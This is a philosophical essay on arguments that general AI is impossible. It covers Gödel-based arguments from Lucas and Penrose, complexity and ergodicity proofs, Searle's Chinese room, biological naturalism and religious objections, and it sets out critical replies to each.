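Searle had pointed out that people once used steam engines and telegraph systems as metaphors for the mind, and he thought the computer was another such metaphor. Deutsch replied in a 2012 essay that this time it is not a metaphor, because the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. But universality shows at most that a computer could simulate a brain, which Searle had already accepted. He wanted to know why the simulation would be a mind. In the passage quoted on LessWrong, Deutsch says that everyone who thought general AI impossible had failed to understand what universality implies. Someone who believes this will naturally respond to Searle by explaining universality again.

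Ines should ask her opponents what would happen if someone ran a perfect simulation of a human brain. Walter expects that it would talk as sensibly as his old colleagues but understand nothing. His sister Clara believes that God gives each person a soul, which does the reasoning, so she expects the simulation to babble. A follower of Penrose would say that no digital computer could run it. All three reject the argument, but Ines would waste her time talking to Walter about neurons, because he already agrees with her about what the simulation would do. She should discuss neurons with Clara, who has made a prediction about how a brain would behave without a soul.

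The premises also limit how far a person can consistently doubt the conclusion. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in each of the four premises should have a credence of at least 0.6 in the conclusion, because the probability that at least one premise is false can't be more than 0.4. A sceptic with a credence of 0.1 in the conclusion must have doubts about the premises that add up to at least 0.9, which means a doubt of more than 0.2 about at least one of them. Ines can ask which one it is, and a sceptic who doesn't doubt any of them that much has a reason, based on their own beliefs, to reconsider.

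## Mathematical arguments that general AI is impossible

A proof that general AI is impossible would show that at least one premise of the argument that it is possible is false, however plausible each premise looks. Several people have offered such proofs, using logic, the theory of how long computations take, and the mathematics of unpredictable processes. They and their critics accept the same rules of proof, so a critic who rejects the conclusion should be able to identify the step that fails.

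### Gödel's theorem and the mind

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving statements from them, all precise enough that a machine could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic can prove every true arithmetical statement.

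Call such a system S. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G about whole numbers that amounts to "S cannot prove this statement". If S could prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is a kind of calculation. S would then have proved that G is false, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it cannot prove G, which means G is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

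1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true match the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it cannot produce that system's Gödel statement as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the statement is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot.
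5. The same reasoning applies to any machine anyone might propose, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Adding the Gödel statement G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the result is a different machine with its own Gödel statement. Giving the machine a rule for adding Gödel statements indefinitely doesn't help either, because the rule becomes part of the machine's formal system, and Gödel's method works on the enlarged system too.

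Turing had considered an argument of this type in 1950. He replied that people also make mistakes, and that someone who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas says he doesn't have to outdo them all at once. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must name one definite machine as a model of the mind, and he then finds something that machine cannot do. He claims only that minds and machines differ, and he admits that the question the machine cannot answer is rather trivial.

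People have similar limits, however. Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, thought Lucas's argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, he offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, it is true, and everyone else can consistently assert it. That doesn't show that they have a kind of mind he lacks.

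### Can people certify their own consistency?

Lucas assumes that a person can see that G is true. But Gödel proved only that G is true if S is consistent, and a machine with enough arithmetic can prove the same conditional about its own system. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that S is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if a person is equivalent to such a machine, the person cannot prove that the machine is consistent.

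Lucas answers that a mind can step outside the system and argue informally for its consistency. Gerhard Gentzen did something similar when he proved elementary number theory consistent using principles from outside it, though a doubter can question those principles. But it is not clear how a person could step outside everything they believe. Someone who thinks people are machines will regard a person's informal arguments as more output from the same machine.

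The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to them. Lucas objected that people's contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies". In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, but people are not prepared to assert just anything. This is a fair reply to the idea that people are grossly inconsistent, but a weaker one to the idea that their reasoning contains a hidden contradiction. Lucas himself mentions early set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent.

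Machines, like people, need not be infallible. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), which offers a theorem about agents that may make mistakes, notes that Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman both objected to assuming that people are infallible. A program could follow its code exactly and still guess, contradict itself and take things back, as mathematicians do. For example, a computer chip may multiply perfectly while the language model running on it writes that 7 × 8 is 54. Lucas says that a self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's results, because its corrections would follow rules. But to claim an advantage over it, he would have to know that its settled opinions contain no contradiction, and nobody knows that even about the settled opinions of mathematicians.

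The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added that Lucas had shown at most that people either are not machines or are machines whose program they cannot understand. Suppose Ines hands Walter, the retired logic teacher, ten million lines of code and tells him that they describe his own mathematical mind. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They could help Walter write out the program's Gödel statement, but they could not assure him that the program is consistent, and without that assurance he cannot tell whether the statement is true.

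Penrose's 1994 version doesn't require anyone to inspect a program. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption that F captures all her reasoning, is then sound too, so she can see that the Gödel statement of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that statement, even though it should be able to prove everything she can work out if F captures all her reasoning. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no formal system captures her reasoning.

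The argument now depends on the mathematician knowing that her own reasoning is sound. Chalmers argued that the claim that she knows this leads to a contradiction by itself. If he is right, the contradiction at the end of Penrose's argument does not show that she isn't a machine. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed to the history of the four-colour theorem, according to which any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Penrose replied that mathematicians make correctable mistakes, but that some truths are "unassailable" and only these matter to his argument. McDermott found this too vague. It is hard to see how anyone in 1885 could have known that Kempe's result was not unassailable without finding the mistake.

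Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some arithmetical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas thinks Gödel clearly rejected the second possibility, but Gödel had proved only that one or the other holds.

Even if Lucas's argument succeeded, it would not rule out general AI. Lucas accepts that people can build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, though not all of it at once, and that a sufficiently complicated system of "valves and relays" might one day have a mind of its own. He would no longer call that system a machine, because nobody could predict its behaviour from the way its parts worked. But it would still be an artefact, and for general AI to be possible, some artefact need only be able to match human intelligence. A system could also run Walter's dairy farm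 without recognising its own Gödel statement.

### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no one could feasibly create a mechanical mind by training it on examples of human behaviour, though they do not dispute that such a mind is possible. In their argument, an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, works under much better conditions than any real engineer.

Ingenia can sample freely from the distribution of human behaviour, meaning the whole pattern of situations people face and how they respond. Each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The samples contain no errors and no bias. Ingenia may use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and knows that a suitable program exists. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies this condition:

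Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things people might do in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n is the length of the longest description of a situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might do 50 of them in a given situation, random guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time. The program only has to beat that by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, though not too quickly. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success is not negligible.

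Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and claim that it is intractable, meaning that no method solves it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Their proof compares it with another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of pairs, each consisting of a string of digits and a single bit, and one of two cases is guaranteed to hold. Either some short, fast program predicts the bit perfectly from the string, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, given the standard assumption that the hardest problems of this class have no fast solution.

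Suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Someone could feed it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the bits as behaviours. They could run it several times and test the best resulting program on fresh pairs. That program would beat chance if a perfect predictor existed, and would not otherwise. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if Hirahara's assumption holds. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia has no such method, and that real engineers, who work under worse conditions, have even less hope. They infer that today's impressive systems are "decoys" that must go wrong in exponentially many situations.

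Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts the reasoning about Perfect-vs-Chance but finds that this problem differs from the one in the story about Ingenia. The pairs in the story come from human behaviour, while those in the proof can come from any distribution that a fast program could generate. A method might therefore fail on the artificial pairs of Perfect-vs-Chance and still learn human behaviour well. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved that no fast method can learn every pattern of this sort, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s.

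Guerzhoy exposes the mistake by replacing human behaviour with the task of sorting the photographs in ImageNet, an image collection, into categories. With the mathematics unchanged, the same proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to sort the photographs, but neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Similarly, finding a school timetable is intractable in general, but schools manage it every year because the particular problem a school faces is rarely among the hardest.

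A defender might reply that human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues do say that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Guerzhoy foresees this reply and answers that if someone encrypts messages with a secret key and the data leave out the key, nobody could learn to predict the encrypted text, but this is hardly an interesting failure of artificial intelligence. If the data include the person's intermediate steps, the task may become much easier. He also notes that particular learning systems have built-in tendencies that suit particular kinds of data, as some neural networks suit images. A proof would have to show that no such tendencies suit human behaviour, which would require a mathematical description of human behaviour that nobody has. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that the task is tractable, only that nobody has proved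 otherwise.

Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures were intractable, then either the standard assumption about hard problems is false or something astronomically unlikely happened here. One could object that evolution had no target to match, whereas Ingenia has to match one that already exists. But this objection also weakens the original argument, because general AI does not have to match that target either. A system could be generally intelligent while choosing actions that few people would choose.

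### Processes that do not repeat themselves

Landgrebe and Smith argue from the mathematics of complex systems. In their sense, a complex system keeps changing, depends on its context and never settles into a fixed range of possible states. They regard a person in a natural and social environment as such a system. Computers run algorithms, and they say algorithms implement mathematical models. So if nobody can build an adequate model of the mind, no amount of computing power will reproduce what the mind does.

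The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ, and what happens to one case depends on where it started and what has happened to it since.

They illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. If a player starts with $100 and plays twice, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, but a player who wins once and loses once has only $90. Over a long game nearly everyone wins about half the time, so the typical factor per round is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, a loss of about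 5 per cent. After 100 rounds the typical player has about 50 cents, while the average wealth is about $13,000 because a few players have become very rich.

Machine learning adjusts a system until its average error on a set of examples is small. The usual guarantee that the system will also do well on new cases holds only if those cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this guarantee never applies to human life, because human life is non-ergodic and always produces cases from a different distribution. They accept that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, but reply that this shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training would find it. They also object that the result assumes a fixed function, while the world changes.

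The argument has two gaps. First, the gamble is non-ergodic, but anyone can model it in a line or two of code. A learner who watched a few hundred rounds could work out the two multipliers and apply them to new sums of money. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then the obstacle is the complexity of those systems, and the mathematics of ergodicity alone does not show that attempts to overcome it will fail. Second, the lack of a guarantee of success does not make failure certain. Someone who learns to drive in Belgium has no statistical guarantee of coping with the roads of Peru, but may still cope.

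### Their replies to the simulation argument

Landgrebe and Smith also give three replies to the argument that a computer could simulate a brain because, by Deutsch's principle, a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.

- The principle is a conjecture and not a theorem, and physics offers only very incomplete models of nature.
- To run the simulation, someone would need the equations for a particular brain and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the environment with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody could obtain all this.
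- An exact simulation of one brain would reproduce a single history of a non-ergodic system. It would not predict what happens in an open environment.

Deutsch compares his principle to the conservation of energy, which supports the point that the principle is not a theorem. The point about particles is a strong objection to copying a particular person atom by atom, but general AI does not require such a copy. The reply about a single history fails because a person also lives only a single history. A simulated woman would not have to forecast the weather or the stock market to be intelligent, only respond to them as sensibly as the original woman does.

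### Does the argument prove too much?

People also learn from limited experience of a world that keeps changing. A woman who grew up before the internet may now do all her banking online, although her childhood contained no examples of it. If a changing environment made learning from the past useless, people would be unintelligent too.

Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. As materialists, they cannot explain it by something non-physical, so they accept that at least one kind of physical system can cope with a non-ergodic world. They deny that a computer could do so, because they hold that a computer needs an adequate mathematical model and a brain does not.

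A program need not contain a model of everything it deals with. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through months of weather that no one could have forecast, because it responds to the temperature. Handling a conversation is vastly harder, and the thermostat doesn't show that a program could do it. But it does show that a device can respond well to a process that nobody can forecast. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that every program able to cope with open-ended situations must include the kind of model that nobody can build. Their paper asserts this but does not prove it.

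They also say that much human skill is unconscious, and that nobody could ever supply training data for it. This might be true if the data has to come from written records, but it is less obviously true for a robot that learns by trial and error, much as a child learns to walk.

Landgrebe and Smith do not regard the failures of current tests as proof of their thesis, but they predict that better tests will show that machines cannot cope with sequences "absent from their training material". These tests would use continually renewed data that developers have kept out of training and cannot optimise for. Two results from the month before their paper count against this prediction as they word it. GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, and an OpenAI model produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which cannot have been in its training data because nobody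 had one. Landgrebe and Smith could still reply that puzzles and proofs are what they call "logic systems", which explicit equations can capture, and that only open-ended life is a fair test.

### What remains in dispute

Argument has narrowed all these disputes, and in some cases the sceptics have changed their claims. In 1961 Lucas wrote that Gödel's theorem seemed to him to prove mechanism false. By 1990 he disclaimed any "simple knock-down proof" and offered a method for refuting each proposed machine in turn. Smith has likewise moved from claiming that general AI is impossible in principle to claiming that nobody could obtain the necessary models in practice. Guerzhoy's reply to van Rooij and colleagues appeared in the same journal as their proof. The parties did not need to agree about what a mind is, because they agreed on what would count as a gap in a proof.

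The dispute over the argument from Gödel's theorem now depends on whether mathematicians know that their own reasoning is sound. The dispute over van Rooij and colleagues' argument depends on whether human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest patterns a fast program could generate. The disputed premise in Landgrebe and Smith's argument is that a program can cope with open-ended situations only if someone has modelled those situations adequately.

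None of these premises is a theorem, and a proof that depends on one of them can be no more convincing than that premise. If a reader accepts every mathematical step of the proof about Ingenia but is only 30 per cent confident that human behaviour is hard to learn in the required way, the proof justifies about 30 per cent confidence in its conclusion, plus whatever support the reader has from elsewhere. Saying that general AI has been "formally proved" infeasible obscures this, because it makes the premise seem as certain as the mathematics.

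The disputes also change in kind once judgement replaces a formal premise. Whether human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst cases is an empirical question. Cognitive scientists and engineers can investigate it by finding out which parts of that behaviour machines learn and how much data they need. Landgrebe and Smith's doubt that people could ever create the required mathematics is a forecast about human ingenuity. It deserves the weight of an informed opinion, and other informed opinions may counterbalance it.

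Lucas's premise that people are consistent is the most likely to lead to a framework disagreement. He suggested in 1976 that people must assume their own consistency to think at all, much as they must assume that nature is uniform. That makes the assumption something like a hinge commitment. Lucas may well be right that nobody can do without it, but that wouldn't make it true, and a machine could rely on the same unproved assumption.

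## Objections from what minds are made of

Lucas looked for something that a person could do and a machine could not. Other sceptics are willing to concede that a machine might do everything a person does, but they deny that this would give it a mind, either because of what it is made of or because it merely runs a program.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument of this kind is in Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle was responding to Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A program of this type could report that the man did not eat the hamburger, although this is not in the story. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story, a view Searle called strong AI. He had no objection to weak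 AI, which uses programs as tools for studying the mind.

He asks readers to imagine the following:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes alone.
3. He receives a third batch, with rules for handing back certain symbols in response to others.
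4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the second batch a story, the third batch questions and the symbols he hands back answers.
5. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, yet he has done everything a computer running the program would do. He concludes that running a program, whatever the program, is never enough for understanding. A program has syntax, meaning rules for handling symbols by their form, but no semantics, meaning that the symbols don't stand for anything to the computer.

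According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stacks of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that nothing inside a man can understand Chinese unless he does. But if the rules he had memorised were a chess program written in a numerical code, he could beat strong players by reciting numbers, without knowing he was playing chess. His ignorance of chess would not show that the process in his head played badly, and his ignorance of Chinese may likewise be weak evidence about the process that produces the Chinese answers. Intuition is also a poor guide at the scale involved. If the program needed a trillion multiplications for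 each word and Searle did one a second, each word would take him about 32,000 years. None of this shows that the system understands. Searle complained that his critics just insisted that it must, and good answers prove nothing to someone who doubts that answers reveal understanding.

Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols were connected to things in the world. Searle imagines himself in the robot's control room, where some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he hands out move the arms. He doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He adds that supporters of the reply concede his main point, because they admit that handling symbols is not enough without causal connections to the world. His critics could accept this and still hold that a program with the right connections would understand.

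Another reply proposes a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes and has a man open and close the valves by following a rule book. He thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He says the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not a real brain's power to produce understanding.

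Searle's slogan is that simulation is not duplication. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, and he sees no reason why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, but a simulated calculator really does add. So simulation duplicates some things and not others. Searle needs a separate reason to think that understanding is more like rain than like addition, and the Chinese room is meant to provide it.

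### Functionalism and the replaced neurons

Searle's main target was functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes as the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles and "not by the stuff (neurons, transistors) that plays those roles". On this view, pain is roughly whatever state results from injury and makes a creature wince and want relief. Computational functionalists add that the roles are computational, so any machine that runs the right computations has the mental states. Functionalists can consider a system's inner organisation as well as its behaviour, so they can deny that Maudlin's giant look-up table has a mind.

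In functionalists' best-known thought experiment, a surgeon replaces one of a woman's neurons with a silicon device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have. The surgeon then replaces the rest one by one. Since each device does its neuron's job, the woman talks and acts as she always has. If her consciousness depended on living cells, it would have vanished at one particular swap, or faded while she went on describing sunsets just as before. Both seem hard to believe, so functionalists conclude that she was conscious throughout.

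An objector can accept the story and reject the conclusion. The philosopher Ned Block points out that the argument begs the question, because if consciousness depends on the substrate, the swaps do affect it. The woman needn't notice, since her experience can change without her being aware of it.

Other objectors doubt that the swaps could work as described. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon substitute would have to detect it in too many places to be practical. Some nerve impulses also seem to protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which ties its signalling to its metabolism. Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher, made a broader objection in his February 2026 talk *The Cyborg Myth*. He compares the story to the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced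 one at a time. Each plank had a definite job, and the ship could stay in dry dock during repairs. But Jaeger argues that nobody can list everything a living cell may do, and that a surgeon can't switch a brain off to work on it.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could build exact substitutes for neurons, but the two answers have different implications for general AI. On Block's answer, the woman could lose her inner life and keep all her abilities. On Cao's or Jaeger's, a silicon brain would behave differently from a living one. It would not have to be less able, just as a pocket calculator multiplies differently from a schoolchild but makes fewer mistakes.

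### Minds that keep themselves alive

Anil Seth develops the case for biological naturalism in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He uses the term for the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Searle had used it for the view that conscious states are higher-level properties of brain processes.

Seth first points out that the same software gives the same result on any suitable computer, but nobody has found a clear line between software and hardware in a brain, where signals, chemistry, structure and metabolism continually alter one another. He also cites an argument that a computer needs a lot of energy to keep a program independent of its hardware, because it has to correct errors constantly. Brains use so little energy that they probably don't work this way.

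Seth then connects consciousness with staying alive. He thinks that people experience the brain's best guesses about what is causing the signals it receives. Guesses about the outside world help a person find out what is there, while guesses about the body, felt as moods and emotions, mainly help to keep the body alive. Even a single neuron works to keep itself intact, and cells continually rebuild their own parts and boundaries, a process biologists call autopoiesis. Seth suspects that conscious experience is inseparable from autopoiesis, though he doesn't claim to have proved this. He considers conscious AI unlikely if AI keeps developing as it has, and more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

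In the commentary *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, they could support the claim that some machines are conscious as easily as the claim that none are.

The philosopher Evan Thompson, a leading advocate of the kind of enactivism that explains mind through the self-producing organisation of living things, considers whether every organism can feel in *Could All Life Be Sentient*. *Transforming Agency* (2024) gives three conditions that researchers in this tradition set for agency. An agent must make itself a distinct individual, have its own norms by which things can go well or badly for it, and, roughly, be a source of activity rather than merely react to its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. A chatbot arguably fails the first two, because engineers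 built it and nothing seems to go well or badly for it. But even if all living things can feel, it does not follow that only living things can, which is the claim sceptics about machine consciousness need.

Seth separates these questions from ability. He treats intelligence as a matter of what a system can do, and he accepts that an accurate enough simulation of an intelligent process may be intelligent, though it might not be conscious. A person can therefore accept nearly all of his argument and still expect general AI. In April 2026, *404 Media* reported that Alexander Lerchner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, had argued that no computational system will ever be conscious. The article, *Google DeepMind Paper Argues LLMs Will Never Be Conscious*, presents this as an apparent conflict with the company's talk of general AI, but the two are compatible if general AI is defined by ability.

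### Picking out what matters

Jaeger and his co-authors go further and argue that life sets a limit on what machines can do. The argument in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) runs roughly as follows:

1. The world contains no fixed list of the things that might matter to a creature, so before it can solve a problem it must work out what is relevant.
2. An algorithm can work only within a frame, meaning a set of things it can represent and rules for handling them, that someone has supplied.
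3. An algorithm for choosing the frame would need a frame of its own, and so on without end.
4. So no algorithm can work out what is relevant.
5. Organisms do this all the time, so what they do is not an algorithm.

Jaeger and colleagues explain the difference by self-production. An organism must keep itself going or die, so some things are good for it and others are bad. A machine has no such stake, and its goals come from outside. They call it a "pipe dream" to hope for purely algorithmic systems that think and act like people. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) had reached a similar conclusion about general AI in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They argued that nobody can list in advance all the uses an object may have, and that only organisms can exploit new uses. A brick, for instance, can prop open a door, crack a nut or hold down a tarpaulin.

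The third premise seems to apply to organisms too, unless something stops the regress for them. Jaeger and colleagues say that evolution stops it for bacteria. Trial and error over countless generations left bacteria with habits of approaching food and avoiding poison, so no bacterium ever had to choose a frame. But if trial and error can do this for bacteria, it is unclear why trial and error during training could not do something similar for a program. Jaeger and colleagues can answer that the program would still be pursuing someone else's goal. However, skill in pursuing a goal does not depend on where the goal comes from. A locksmith opens doors because customers ask her to, and she still has to notice which features of a jammed lock matter.

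Jaeger and colleagues also shift between two claims. The first is that an algorithm may mimic parts of the process but can never capture it "in its entirety". The second is that no algorithm could act like a human being. People also overlook relevant things, so a program could miss some and still do as well as a person. To establish the second claim, Jaeger and colleagues would have to show that programs must miss things that people reliably notice.

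Engineers have begun to use the theory. *Realize What Matters* (2026) translates relevance realization into computational principles for organising more information than a reasoner can hold in mind at once. Turning the theory into a program makes the dispute easier to test, because researchers can compare what the program and people pick out as relevant. It doesn't refute Jaeger, who expects programs to mimic the process.

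### What will the machine fail to do?

Ines could put that question to each of these sceptics. Searle cannot name any failure in conversation, because he stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Seth's thesis about consciousness doesn't predict one either, though he raises the possibility that some forms of intelligence depend on living tissue in ways no computer could simulate well enough. Jaeger's answer is the most definite, since he and his co-authors say algorithms cannot truly improvise in situations nobody has prepared them for.

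Anyone who names a task that machines will fail at has made an empirical claim. Ines might suggest sending a machine to an unfamiliar farm with a vague instruction, such as to get the place ready for winter, and comparing its results with those of people equally new to it. If the machine did as well as the people across many such tasks, Jaeger could say that it was only mimicking a sense of what matters. But mimicry that good would be general AI by the standard of ability, and his argument would no longer set a limit on it.

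If "general AI" refers to ability, the objection gives no reason to doubt that it is possible unless the sceptic can name a task the machine would fail. The objection may still matter a great deal, because whether a machine feels anything bears on how people ought to treat it, and someone talking to one after a bereavement may care whether it understands.

The sceptic's best reply is that ability without understanding is brittle, or that it isn't intelligence at all. The first reply can be tested, because it predicts that a system without understanding will fail when circumstances change, as Marcus expects of today's models. But if ability cannot be robust without understanding, then a machine that coped with every change for years would have to understand. So nobody can consistently make this reply and also accept Searle's story, in which the room answers perfectly and understands nothing.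 A sceptic might instead say only that understanding usually makes ability robust, but then a machine's robustness would still be some evidence that it understands.

The objection that ability without understanding isn't intelligence adds nothing new to test. The dispute is then about either what "intelligence" means, as between Chen and some of his critics, or what understanding is, as between Ines and Walter.

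### Evidence about substrate

Searle allowed that Martians might think with brains made of something other than neurons. He called this "an empirical question", like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's. But a chemist can test a substitute for chlorophyll by checking whether it produces sugar. Searle has ruled out intelligent behaviour as proof of understanding, and he doesn't say what else to look for in an unfamiliar material. He says people attribute minds to dogs and apes because they can't make sense of the animals' behaviour otherwise, and because they can see that the animals are made of similar stuff, with eyes, a nose and skin. Walter reasoned about his granddaughter in much the same way. This method suits animals, but it can't show whether a very different material could support thought.

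Seth offers something closer to a test, using measures of causal closure that physicists and neuroscientists have developed. These estimate how far a system's large-scale behaviour depends only on its large-scale state. A working computer is closed in this sense by design, since a programmer who knows the state of the software can ignore the individual transistors. Nobody knows how far this is true of brains. If neuroscientists found that they could predict and control a brain's activity just as well without knowing about its metabolism, that would be evidence that a silicon version would behave like the original. If they found that the chemical details always mattered, a faithful copy would look much harder to build. Neither finding would show whether the copy would be conscious, or what its experience would be like.

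Replacing some of a patient's neurons with machine parts would be a more direct experiment. "Do the swaps!" Jaeger tells his opponents, although in the same talk he says that computational functionalism cannot be tested even in principle. The experiment could test his claim that machine parts can't do what cells do. It would not test Block's point, because the patient would report feeling the same whether or not her experience had changed. A functionalist would treat that report as evidence that she was still conscious, but a biological naturalist might not.

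These objections fall into different categories under the four questions. The main step of the Chinese room argument relies on the intuition that nothing in the room understands, which a functionalist need not share, even though the argument looks like a proof. Neither side could name an observation that would settle the matter, so it is mainly a framework disagreement over whether the right organisation is enough for understanding. Seth's view raises a similar disagreement about consciousness, but it also includes empirical claims about brains. His suggestion that some forms of intelligence may need living tissue is entirely empirical.

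Jaeger's argument mixes the most kinds of claim. His claim that algorithms cannot deal with open situations is empirical, though he presents it as following from a formal limit like Gödel's. Part of the dispute may also be about definitions. He says that present computer designs cannot support selfhood or sentience "as we define these concepts in the living world". If being alive is part of the definition, his opponents can agree and still ask what the machine will be unable to do.

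## Religious objections

Many religious thinkers connect the mind with the soul, whereas Searle and Seth connect it with living matter. Turing answered nine objections to thinking machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), beginning with the religious one. As he stated it, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but to no other animal and no machine, so no animal or machine can think.

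### Turing's reply

Turing rejected the whole argument but answered it in theological terms. He said it implied a serious limit on God's power. Even an omnipotent God can't make one equal to two, but he could surely give a soul to an elephant, perhaps along with a better brain for the soul to use. Turing thought the same was true of machines. People who built one would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do. Like parents, they would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

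This reply shows that the doctrine of the soul does not by itself rule out thinking machines, because something that has no soul might still be able to receive one. A believer may answer that God could give a machine a soul but never would. The believer would have to support that claim about God's intentions from scripture or tradition. The believer may add that if God had to supply the soul, engineers could not make a machine think by their own efforts. But many Christians believe that God directly creates every child's soul, and they still accept that couples can have children who think.

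Turing was careless about other religions. To show that the line between humans and animals looked arbitrary, he asked how Christians regard "the Moslem view that women have no souls". Islam does not teach this, and the Qur'an promises forgiveness and reward to believing women as well as men. The mistake doesn't affect his point about omnipotence, but it gave Muslim readers good reason to distrust him.

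### What would a machine without a soul fail to do?

In the *Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes, a Catholic, predicted that a machine without a rational soul would fall short in two ways. It might utter words, but it could not arrange them to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, as even very dull people can. He added that it would fail at some tasks, however well it did others, because reason can deal with any situation while a mechanism needs a special arrangement of parts for each. Walter's sister Clara similarly expected a simulated brain to babble because it has no soul.

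Descartes's two predictions were empirical claims, although a religious doctrine inspired them. Language models are strong evidence against the first, since they reply sensibly to most of what people say to them. The second resembles Marcus's complaint that the models' skills don't carry over to new situations, and researchers can test it without mentioning the soul.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, thought the soul was what makes a body a living human body, not a separate thing inside it. His view is the basis of the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Note comparing human and artificial intelligence. On this view, spirit and matter form a single nature in a human being, and the spirit does not normally know anything without the body. Followers of Aquinas, called Thomists, therefore expect brain damage to harm a person's reasoning.

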